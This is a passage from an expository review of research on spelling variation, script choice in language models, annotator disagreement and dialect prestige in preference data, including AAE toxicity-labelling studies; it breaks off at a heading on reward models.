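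Scores on the other tasks changed less. LuxemBERT's sentiment scores varied by no more than two points, and it scored about 50 on the sentence-pair task regardless of its training data, which suggests it had learned very little. Lutgen and colleagues interpret the flat moderation scores as a sign that the normaliser achieves little. The scores may instead be flat because moderators' decisions have little to do with spelling.

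The large gains on customer intent may come partly from longer training, especially the gains on standard text, where exposure to odd spellings has no obvious reason to help. The combined training set is twice the size of either version alone, so with the number of passes through the data fixed, the model also gets twice as many updates. Three of the seven tasks had 701 training sentences or fewer. Training on two copies of the standard version would have separated the effects, but the paper reports no such run.

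The part-of-speech results avoid this difficulty because the standard and non-standard training sets are the same size. Switching from standard to non-standard training raised LuxemBERT's score by 7.3 points on non-standard text and lowered it by 0.6 on standard text. For mBERT, the gain was 13.8 points and the drop was 0.4. On this task at least, exposure to real spelling variation made the models more robust and barely lowered their scores on standard text.

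All seven tasks measure how well a model reads, so a developer could accept the results, train on every spelling Luxembourgers use, and still want the model to write in the official spelling.

### How a model settles on a script

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models to see how the models come to write in one script or another. They studied two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and added the older Llama 2 for the first experiment.

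A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes output. The *logit lens* applies the final read-out step to earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. Gurgurov and colleagues had language models transliterate Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. When Llama 2 transliterated the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the logit lens showed the fragments *ka*, *adu* and *va* in Latin letters in the middle and upper layers, before the Devanagari letters appeared.

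To measure this, Gurgurov and colleagues took each of the last ten layers and calculated the share of generation steps at which a romanised fragment was the top prediction with a probability above 0.1. Such fragments appeared in these layers for all five output scripts, although neither the input nor the requested output was in Latin letters. The researchers treat this as evidence that the romanised form can be decoded from these layers, but do not claim that the model needs it.

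Their next experiment changed the script directly. They ran 900 sentences through each model in native script and in romanised form, for both Hindi and Arabic, and averaged the activations (the numbers a layer produces) for each version. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a steering direction for that layer:

*v* = (Latin average − native average) / length of (Latin average − native average)

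While the model wrote, they added α*v* to the activations of every layer, where α sets the strength. Reversing the sign of α pushes the output towards the native script. At a strength of 0.25, most answers switched script in either direction and largely kept their meaning. For example, a Hindi question about time management, written in Devanagari, received a Hindi answer in Latin letters.

Even here, pushing towards Latin was less reliable than pushing towards the native script, which worked almost every time at low strengths. Gurgurov and colleagues then averaged the Hindi and Arabic directions and applied the result to other languages, where it usually turned Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin. In reverse, its effect varied by language, with Polish sometimes drifting towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic.

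Finally, they looked for the components responsible. An *attention head* is a small part of a layer that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Using 50 sentence pairs, they copied the activation of one head at a time from a native-script run into a Latin-script run, and measured how much this raised the log-odds that the next fragment would be in native script. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, five heads in the later layers had the largest effects. On 70 new prompts, copying those five at every step changed Hindi answers from Latin letters to Devanagari every time, while copying them only at the first step did so in 36% of cases. Copying five randomly chosen heads never did.

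No such group of heads controls Latin output. Copying the five heads in the opposite direction, again at every step, produced Latin letters in 77% of cases, and many other heads each contributed a little. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the ten most influential heads, 20% of native-script answers came out in Latin letters, but no Latin answer changed to native script. They conclude that a compact mechanism produces non-Latin scripts, while the model as a whole produces Latin output as its fallback.

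The heads identified using Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, which included Russian, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The effect was weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, possibly because more heads are involved in choosing the script. Serbian was not among the test languages, but *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) tried similar steering on speech recognition, where a transcript of spoken Serbian can be written in either alphabet.

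A developer can therefore treat script as a setting, largely separate from what an answer means. A plain instruction will often be enough to set the script, as will a conversion program for Serbian. But a developer cannot use this setting to choose between Bokmål and Nynorsk, which use the same alphabet, or between rival spellings of Hindi in Latin letters.

### Why Latin is not a neutral default

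A model that passes through Latin letters internally need not show them to its users, so these findings don't make Latin script the natural common ground. The models most likely fall back on Latin because of the text they learned from, and other training text might have produced a different fallback.

Models can also do worse in Latin letters than in native script. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grasp implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using the same multiple-choice questions in both scripts. Pooled over languages and models, accuracy was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin, but the difference varied widely. Qwen3-32B scored 23 points higher in native script on Malayalam, Command-A did equally well in both scripts on Hindi, and a few combinations of model and language scored slightly higher in Latin.

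*TUMLU* found the opposite for Crimean Tatar, where all three models in the comparison did better in Latin than in Cyrillic. This is probably because one of the largest multilingual text collections contains about 21.4 million Crimean Tatar words in Latin letters and 1.9 million in Cyrillic. Together, these results suggest that a model handles a language best in whichever script it has seen more of.

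Gurgurov and colleagues asked a model for a short story in Marathi, which shares the Devanagari script with Hindi. When they forced the answer into Latin letters, the model wrote a story in Hindi. When they instead typed the request in Latin letters, without any intervention, the model treated the Marathi word for "story" as something to cook and began to discuss ingredients. This is a single prompt and a small model, but it shows that changing the script can also change the language of the answer and how the model interprets the request.

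There are still good reasons for using Latin letters in some settings. Singh and colleagues kept them for their main benchmark to match how South Asians type messages. *DATASHI* (Monir and Baou, 2026) also uses them for Tashlhiyt, an Amazigh (Berber) language of southern Morocco. The Moroccan institute for Amazigh culture adopted the Tifinagh alphabet as its standard in 2003, but few people can read it, and Latin letters dominate in research and online. Both teams justify their choice by what particular writers do, which is a better argument than neutrality. That argument would not support Latin letters for readers who use Cyrillic or Arabic script every day.

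### The case for and against normalising spelling

The strongest justification for normalising spelling is scarcity, because a model that has only a few thousand sentences to learn from benefits from every repetition of a word form. Monir and Baou asked 34 Tashlhiyt speakers to translate English sentences and spell them however they liked. The phrase for "at that moment" could be spelled *ghakudan*, *ghakudane*, *gha kudan* or *rakudan*, which a model processes as unrelated strings. Seven experts then rewrote 1,500 of the sentences in a standard Latin spelling. The number of distinct word forms fell from 4,583 to 3,683, even though the experts increased the total number of words by splitting many that had been run together. Each form now occurs 3.3 times on average, up from 2.3.

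Normalising also makes output consistent, which was the reason for normalising the Belarusian data, but Nigerian Pidgin has no default norm to aim at. It has about 100 million speakers, and linguists proposed spelling systems for it in 2009 and 2021, but ordinary writers have adopted neither. In *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin*, Lin, Scholman and colleagues (2024) found *because* 265 times and *bikos* 1,108 times in a single Pidgin Bible. They generated further plausible spellings from the way words sound and added them to the training data, together with real text from other sources. This raised sentiment classification by 2.1 points and translation into English by 1.4 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. The result agrees with the Luxembourgish part-of-speech results in showing that a model that has to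 read varied spelling can learn from variation directly.

Normalising Pidgin spelling also erases social meaning. Pidgin writers usually spell "thing" as in English, and those who write *tin* may do so to distance themselves from English. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, showed people pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as *never* and *nvr*, and had them rate how formal each tweet was and how careful and how old its writer seemed. Overall, language models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones. So models can learn much of what spelling conveys, provided that their training text still contains these variant spellings.

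Normalisers can also change more than spelling. Monir and Baou's experts replaced a regional verb ending with another one, which changes the grammar of the sentence and hides where its writer comes from. But they kept everyday loanwords and left out official coinages that few speakers use. The corpus is therefore prescriptive about verb endings and descriptive about vocabulary, and a model trained on the standardised half would learn the results of both policies as ordinary Tashlhiyt.

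How much this loss matters depends on the use. A search engine that treats *tin* and *thing* as the same word does not harm a Pidgin writer, and German dialect speakers in one survey cared more about tools that understand dialect than about tools that write it. The loss is more serious in text used to train a model to write, because the model will rarely produce the forms that normalisation removed. A developer short of data can train on a normalised copy and keep the original, labelled with its script and, if known, the writer's region. Monir and Baou published both versions of their 1,500 sentences, so other teams can train on what the speakers wrote.

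## What annotators are asked, and when disagreement is information

Suppose an Irish railway company is building an assistant and shows an annotator from Cork two sentences, *Your train is after leaving* and *Your train has just left*. They mean the same thing, but the first is ordinary Irish English and the second is standard English. If the company asks which one she would text to a friend, she picks *after leaving*. If it asks which is correct, she answers that both are. If it asks which one the assistant should use, she picks *has just left*, because a tourist might think that *after leaving* means the train has yet to go.

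An annotator who uses one form when texting friends but recommends another for an assistant that talks to tourists has not contradicted herself. Her first answer is about habit and her second is largely about being understood, so neither commits her to a view about which form is correct. But a company that asks only about her habits will collect honest data and then train its assistant to write a sentence she would have advised against. And if the question about correctness offers only two options, she has to report a preference she does not hold.

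Projects word the question differently. *DiaLLM* (2026), which adapts models to dialects of English, had two native speakers of each variety choose the answer that "sounds more dialectal". The instructions define this as closer to how a speaker might naturally respond, but a caricature can sound very dialectal and still be unnatural. *DialectLLM* (2026) gave Irish annotators a four-point scale for comparing American words and spellings with Irish ones. A rating of 2 means that the Irish form exists but is rare, and also that a voice agent "should understand this term but not generate it". The scale has no rating for annotators who think a word is rare but that an Irish assistant should revive it.

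Other projects keep these questions separate. *DialectGen* (2025) uses a quiz to match annotators to dialects, and tells them to accept a sentence only if it follows the rules of their own variety and means the same as a standard version. Annotators therefore judge what is possible in the dialect, not what anyone should write. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey of German dialect speakers, asks separately whether they would like to use their dialect in every area of life, whether it is unsuited to writing, and whether it should have a standardised spelling. A person can want to use the dialect everywhere without wanting its spelling standardised.

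People may misreport their own usage even when the question is clear. Labov (2009), in *Self-evaluation and linguistic security*, found that New Yorkers reported theirs very inaccurately. Preston (2004), in *the thin line between error and mere variation II*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, recalls that Peter Trudgill found similar mismatches in Norwich. Trudgill called people over-reporters if they claimed to use more of the standard form than they did, and under-reporters if they claimed to use less. The mismatches led linguists to distinguish *overt prestige*, the respect that institutions openly give a variety, from *covert prestige*, the respect it earns within a group as a mark of membership. A developer who wants to know what people write should therefore look at their writing, because annotators are better placed to say what they think of a usage than to report their own.

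### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) names two ways of instructing annotators in natural language processing (NLP). Under the *descriptive* paradigm, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Under the *prescriptive* paradigm, they apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues credit the terms to linguistics and to ethics, which makes a similar division.

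The borrowed terms "prescriptive" and "descriptive" can be confusing when annotators are judging language itself. An annotator who marks *after leaving* as wrong because a teacher once did takes a prescriptive view of English, but the annotation is descriptive if the project asked for personal opinions. If the guidelines instead require annotators to accept every form found in a large collection of Irish texts, the annotation is prescriptive, although the view of language behind it is descriptive.

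Röttger and colleagues ask dataset makers to choose between the two paradigms based on how the data will be used, without ranking one above the other. A dataset made without that choice neither surveys opinions properly nor applies one rule consistently. A researcher who wants to know how Irish readers judge *after leaving* needs descriptive annotation, while a railway with a settled house style needs annotators to apply that style.

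To show the difference, they ran an experiment on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group, but was given only a short definition.

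| Group | What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

*Fleiss' kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

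Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The descriptive group's figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%, which is what results when annotators use one of the two labels about 80% of the time. Their observed agreement of 73.9% is therefore 6 or 7 points above chance out of a possible 33, which is a kappa of about 0.2.

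Kappa can be alarmingly low when most items are uncontroversial, as they are in disputes over usage, where whole paragraphs may contain nothing anyone objects to. If two annotators agree on 92% of sentences and each marks 5% as incorrect, the agreement expected by chance is already 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. Their few disagreements may all concern one construction, but kappa doesn't measure how disagreements are distributed across constructions.

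The control group's result seems the most useful for language projects. Its question mentioned criteria, but its members agreed no better than people reporting their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. If the same is true of usage, annotators asked "Is this correct Belarusian?" will answer according to their own loyalties unless the guidelines say which norm to apply, even though the question sounds like a request to apply a rule. Naming the norm should work well for spelling, at least, since a dictionary can decide most cases, but it would help less when annotators are asked which sentence sounds natural.

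### Why high agreement does not vindicate a rule

Twenty careful annotators may reach a kappa of 1 whether the railway's guidelines classify *after leaving* as an error or as good Irish English. Kappa shows that the annotators followed the rule, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two rules.

Detailed rules can also lead annotators to agree on silly answers. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, cite guidelines that took more than a year to write and required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as saying that she is located in the capital. Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming the agreement scores", because annotators may not believe the choices they agree on.

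Prescriptive annotation still has advantages. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so outsiders can examine and dispute it. Disagreement also becomes useful for quality control, because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. An Irish speaker who objects to the railway's rule can at least find out what it is, which would be impossible if the same assistant had been trained on a thousand unexplained preferences instead.

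Descriptive annotation, like any survey, needs enough of the right people. Suppose 60% of a community prefers *août* to *aout*. Three annotators drawn at random will produce a majority for *aout* about 35% of the time, and fifteen will still do so about 21% of the time. A dataset with three votes per item can show that people disagree, but it poorly estimates the split on any one item.

### How disagreement came to count as evidence

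For a long time, developers of language technology treated disagreement among annotators as a defect. They trained annotators more, had them discuss cases until they agreed, or took a majority vote. Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. They asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to read medical sentences and identify the relation each one expressed between two terms. Some workers thought a sentence about a group of drugs and a disease described a cause, while others thought it described a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not distinguish them either.

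Aroyo and Welty proposed counting how many workers chose each relation. Votes gathered on one relation when a sentence was clear and scattered when it was vague, so the spread showed which sentences were vague. In their experiments, the overall pattern stabilized at 15 to 20 workers per sentence. Medical experts did no better than the crowd overall. They agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and they were more likely to find a relation that the sentence did not state, because they knew it to be true. Teachers who know a grammar rule may be prone to a similar error when they judge ordinary prose.

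This approach became known as *perspectivism*, which keeps individual annotators' judgments instead of merging them into one correct label. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments but may still reduce them to one label at the end. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgments through training and evaluation. If five annotators split three to two over *août*, a weak perspectivist can store just *août*, while a strong one keeps all five judgments.

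Cabitza and colleagues defend the strong form of perspectivism by arguing that a majority can represent its own members badly. In a study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority decision on more than 89% of the images. They also report work by Basile that grouped annotators of hate speech by how similarly they labelled, and found patterns that reflected the annotators' social backgrounds. A developer could look for competing spelling norms in the same way, without asking annotators which norm they follow. Cabitza and colleagues concede that perspectivism costs more, does not fit standard training methods well, and makes models harder to evaluate because there is no single right answer to test them against.

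Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, brought several strands of this work together under the term *human label variation*, which means plausible differences between annotators' labels as opposed to errors. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. The difference between variation and disagreement is clear in usage, where two French speakers who choose *août* and *aout* need not disagree, since each may accept the other's spelling.

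Perspectivists began with plainly subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic, but the survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024) notes that annotators also differ systematically on tasks that look objective. Preference data show the same thing. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error. They go further than Plank's earlier paper and argue that developers should preserve variation because it expresses the plurality of human values, not only because it may improve a model.

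That argument is more persuasive for moral views than for spelling. Few people would consider it a loss if everyone spelled *soap* the same way. But where a spelling marks a region or a political history, as in Belarusian, the case for preserving it is much stronger because of what the spelling means to its users.

Practice has changed more slowly than theory. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and described a "consensus trap" in which the field still treats disagreement as technical noise.

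### Where disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement and sorts its causes into the data, the annotators and the task. All three could divide annotators over the Irish train sentences. The data may lack context, such as whether the passenger is a local or a tourist. Some annotators may come from Cork and others from Boston. For the task, annotators may be asked whether a sentence is correct or what an assistant should write.

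Group membership predicts individual judgments less well than one might expect. Xu and Jurgens cite studies that found gender differences even in syntactic annotation, and that people's ratings of African American English (AAE) varied with their racial attitudes. But other studies found that demographic information explained little, especially for less socially charged tasks. A developer can ask an annotator from Cork whether they accept *after leaving*, and should not assume that they do.

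Xu and Jurgens describe how the field has moved from estimating one hidden true label towards predicting what individuals or groups will say and, more recently, how a whole population's answers will divide. The most successful models let annotators differ but also learn from what they have in common. However, hardly any of these models represent the task annotators were given, so most would treat votes on correctness and votes on what an assistant should write as the same kind of evidence, even though the annotator from Cork would answer the two questions differently.

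### Telling error from variation

A perspectivist still has to discard some labels, because people misread instructions, click the wrong button or answer at random to get paid sooner. Plank lists separating these errors from real variation as an open problem, as do Cabitza and colleagues. Researchers have tried several ways to separate them, and each has problems when applied to language norms.

One way to check an annotator's answer is to ask the same person again. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a single answer is weak evidence of a person's view. With usage, though, inconsistency need not be a mistake. Labov's Macy's employees often pronounced *floor* differently within a few seconds, and he inferred from the change which form they were aiming at. A bilingual or bidialectal annotator may accept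 a form in one sentence and reject it in the next because the second sentence sounds more formal.

Another way is to compare annotators with one another. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so as not to penalise people who got a bad batch. They then label a worker low quality if that worker consistently departs from the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. This protects a minority that has at least two members in the pool. But a lone Taraškievica writer among fifteen annotators who use the official Belarusian norm would look much like someone clicking at random, and the developer would lose the judgments that were hardest to find.

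Annotators' written reasons can help distinguish mistakes ("I misread the question") from differences in usage ("we say it that way at home"). Xu, Santosh and Plank report that such explanations put disagreements in context but do not fully settle which labels are errors. In usage disputes, people often justify a judgment with a reason they have learned, even though they would have made the same judgment without it. Milroy observed this in people who explain what is wrong with *I seen it*.

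The most promising evidence comes from repeated behaviour. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed much of what came from the sentences themselves, and trained a program to recognise the annotator. The program was right 56.5% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. The annotators had stable habits that were hard to see in any one answer.

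Some of those habits concerned how people wrote their explanations, such as their length, so the result does not show that people could be identified by their judgments alone. But it suggests how a developer might study a disputed form. If an annotator sees twenty sentences with the *after* construction and rejects nineteen, the rejections very likely reflect a view and the one acceptance may be a slip. If the annotator rejects ten, the developer can check whether those ten share something, such as a formal setting. Consistency does not prove that a judgment is legitimate, because someone who misunderstands the instructions will do so every time.

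Calling a label an error presupposes a correct answer, and people disagree about what the correct answer is for a contested form. An annotator who marks *aout* as a misspelling is wrong if the question is what the Office québécois de la langue française accepts, but the same label is accurate if the question is what the annotator considers correct. Developers cannot tell whether the label belongs in the data until they decide which question they are asking.

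Quality control can decide whose usage counts without anybody noticing. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) used only annotators from the United States who reported English as their native language, to reduce faulty judgments and disagreements between countries. It gives Australians as an example. The filter is reasonable for a study of American readers, but it removes competent speakers of another variety along with careless workers. The study also rescaled each annotator's scores to a common average and spread. This makes strict and lenient annotators comparable, but it also erases the difference between a purist and someone who thinks that most errors hardly matter.

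The same study avoided asking about grammaticality because most people's knowledge of grammar is implicit. It cites earlier research in which job interviewers judged impolite messages to be ungrammatical. People who sincerely complain about grammar may therefore be reacting to something else, such as rudeness.

### Sincerity, truth and working conditions

Valette (2024) objects in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. An annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, and collecting many such reactions does not make them true of the text. Valette considers Aroyo and Welty's "new theory of truth" a misuse of the term, because they were describing opinions.

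The objection is strong for medical sentences, where a drug either causes a disease or does not. It is weaker for language norms, because they consist partly of what speakers sincerely expect of one another. If nearly all Irish speakers sincerely find *after leaving* acceptable, it is hard to see what further fact could show that they are wrong about Irish English. Valette seems to allow for something like this, remarking that when people annotate languages with few resources, their differences can reflect how they perceive the norm rather than their personal sensitivities. But the objection remains strong where annotators report on somebody else's norm, because they can be sincerely wrong about, for example, what a dictionary contains.

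Valette also objects to annotators' working conditions. Annotation is mostly repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and perspectivists who want to give annotators a voice have left those conditions unchanged. Some of the variation they value may come from fatigue. Valette would rather have trained people build well-documented text collections and analyse them with statistical tools. This is good advice for studying usage, because such collections show what people write better than their own reports do, but they cannot show what people would accept from a machine.

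Fatigue would matter less if its effects cancelled out, but they may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgments shift for a time under stressful conditions. If *p*₀ is the normal probability of preferring one answer, *f* the share of judgments made under strain and δ the shift that strain causes, the recorded preference becomes

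*p* = *p*₀ + *f*δ

With *p*₀ at 50%, a fifth of judgments made under strain and a shift of 15 percentage points in those judgments, the dataset shows a preference of 53%. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions does not remove the extra three points. Shared conditions can also make annotators' judgments more alike, so a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In one illustration, annotators work in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, and 1,000 people provide only about as much evidence as 48 independent annotators.

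These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and the strain they cite comes mainly from studies and reports of content moderation, not preference ranking. They also predict a preference for emotionally validating answers, which has nothing to do with spelling. Tired annotators might fall back on the forms they learned at school, but this is a guess. A developer who stores the time of each judgment could easily check whether the share of standard forms chosen rises during a shift. Agreement scores would not reveal this drift, because annotators who tire in the same way would still agree with each other.

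### Preferring one answer while accepting both

In preference training, annotators normally choose the better of two answers, so the data contain a winner even when both were fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this conceals. They collected recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions, had a language model turn these into prompts, and used three models to produce three answers to each. Twenty Malaysian participants then marked each answer they judged as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all three or none. After filtering, 107 prompts remained, each judged by three participants.

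On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, meaning two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the others. Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. The third answer in each set was the single winner on only 14 prompts, but a majority found it acceptable on 73.

The count of winners is uncertain because two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts, and the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that participants were often willing to accept several answers, but not that the answers expressed coherent points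 of view. Chua and colleagues rely on the written reasons to show that. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

The instructions may also have made participants more accepting, because they stated that there was no single correct answer and that people might disagree. Stricter wording could have lowered the acceptance rate, and a forced choice would have hidden it. Participants judged the content of the answers, so the study does not measure how often people accept two spellings or two dialects.

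When annotators judge usage, it is useful to distinguish what they prefer from what they accept. Imagine two groups of ten French speakers. In each group, six choose an answer with *août* and four choose one with *aout*. Everybody in the first group considers both spellings correct and merely has a favourite, while in the second, each side thinks the other's spelling is a mistake. The preference data are identical, but an assistant that writes *août* would bother nobody in the first group, and four of the ten people in the second would think it had made a spelling mistake.

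A developer can tell the groups apart by also asking annotators whether the rejected answer would have been acceptable. The original choice is still needed to rank answers when several are acceptable. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting several types of feedback for a similar reason, and want datasets to record ties separately from disagreement. Ten people who are indifferent between two spellings differ from ten who are evenly split, with five insisting on each.

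## How dialect prestige enters preference data and reward models

An annotator who texts a cousin *ain't nobody home* may still reject an assistant's answer that contains the phrase, because an employer will look at the label or because the phrase seems odd coming from a machine. The preference record would be the same if the annotator despised African American English (AAE). Linguists explain such choices by prestige, which a variety acquires from who uses it and on what occasions.

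### Prestige and language ideology

Schools, courts and employers give a standard variety *overt prestige* by requiring it and rewarding people who master it. Even people who rarely use the standard tend to recognise its standing, as the employees at Macy's did. But Labov also found that working-class speakers kept using forms they rated as inferior, which he explained as a way of showing they belonged to the group. These forms have *covert prestige*, and someone who avoids them among friends can sound cold or pretentious.

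A *language ideology* is a set of beliefs that ranks ways of speaking and justifies the ranking. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) takes a similar definition from the linguist Michael Silverstein, who stressed the justification. The usual explanation of what is wrong with *I seen it* is one such justification. The most common language ideology is probably the belief that the standard variety is inherently better than the others, which the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green calls a myth. People can believe this without disliking anyone, and speakers of the lower-ranked varieties often believe it too.

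Preference data probably reflect overt prestige much more than covert prestige. A form has covert prestige only among members of the same group, and a commercial assistant belongs to no group. An annotator who follows guidelines and expects a quality check is also closer to taking a school exam than to chatting with friends. Still, some of the resulting preference for Standard American English (SAE) may be a considered view, shared by some speakers of African American English (AAE), of how a chatbot should write.

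### Who judges, and what they are told to reward

Few developers say how they choose annotators, but some documented projects show how this choice can favor the standard variety. The consortium behind the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025) selected outside annotators by testing whether they could find and fix grammar and vocabulary mistakes in model answers. For *MENLO* (2025), which rates answers in 47 languages, a contractor supplied three annotators per language, all of whom had to pass a fluency certification.

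Both checks are sensible, since raters need to be able to read the language. But a test of correcting mistakes favours candidates who agree with the examiner about what counts as a mistake. Someone who leaves a regional form unchanged because it is normal where they come from may lose marks, unless the examiner has allowed for this.

The instructions given to annotators also matter. *IndoPref* (2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian, has annotators rate fluency on a five-point scale, defined as a combination of grammatical correctness, coherence and naturalness. A colloquial answer can be natural and still break the rules of school grammar, but the annotator has to give a single score for both. The two groups of annotators agreed closely on fluency, with a score of 0.862 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. They evidently shared a standard of fluency,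 but it can't be identified from their agreement alone.

The Norwegian project *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) separated language from content. Five master's students, all native speakers, compared pairs of answers for "language quality, naturalness, and grammaticality" and ignored accuracy and length. They could also call two answers equally fluent. Ignoring length keeps a preference for a shorter answer from being mistaken for a preference for the spelling *août*. However, the five were students of computing and language technology who had discussed their disagreements in a training seminar, so they are a narrow sample of Norwegian opinion.

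Ugwuanyi argues, without quoting any guidelines, that developers typically tell annotators to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first, and that this promotes standard English. In the Indonesian and Norwegian projects, grammar is only one of several criteria, but neither project's definition of fluency covers what annotators should do when a sentence is natural but not standard.

Annotators' views of a dialect can enter preference data directly only if the answers contain that dialect, and AAE is rare in them. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over the public preference datasets used to train 13 reward models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average AAE score for each model's training data was between 0.05 and 0.08. Texts by AAE speakers scored 0.39, and SAE versions of those texts scored 0.19. These scores are not percentages of AAE text, and the classifier was trained on tweets,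 so it may give low scores to any long, formal answer. Still, data with a substantial amount of AAE should have scored higher.

Because answers in AAE are so rare, annotators have few chances to vote against them, which complicates the idea that reward models learn annotators' prejudices. Annotators do see misspelled and ungrammatical answers, and a reward model that learns to score those lower may also score AAE lower, even if the annotators have no opinion of AAE.

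### Toxicity labels for African American English

Earlier hate speech research had examined data in which annotators did see plenty of AAE. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) analysed two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. It used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

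The correlations alone do not show that annotators misjudged AAE. The smaller collection began with searches for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may have been unusually rude. The classifiers trained on the labels are more worrying. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Not all of these tweets were harmless, because some had been labelled as hate speech, a separate category. The classifier's overall accuracy was higher on AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

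Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would judge differently if they knew more about the writer. Three separate groups of workers judged the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave five judgments per tweet. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. The third was asked to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of judgments in which workers called an AAE tweet offensive.

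| Information given to annotators | Could offend anyone | Offends the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race of writer | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly affected ratings of whether a tweet offended the annotators themselves. The annotators may have realised that they had misread an ordinary idiom, or they may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. About 75% of the workers were white, so the experiment mostly measures how outsiders read AAE.

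These percentages do not apply directly to preference data, because preference annotators judge a machine's answers rather than strangers' tweets, but the same mechanism could affect their judgments. Developers often want annotators to reject harmful answers, and an annotator who mistakes an AAE idiom for an insult will reject the answer that contains it.

### Seventeen reward models and two kinds of AAE

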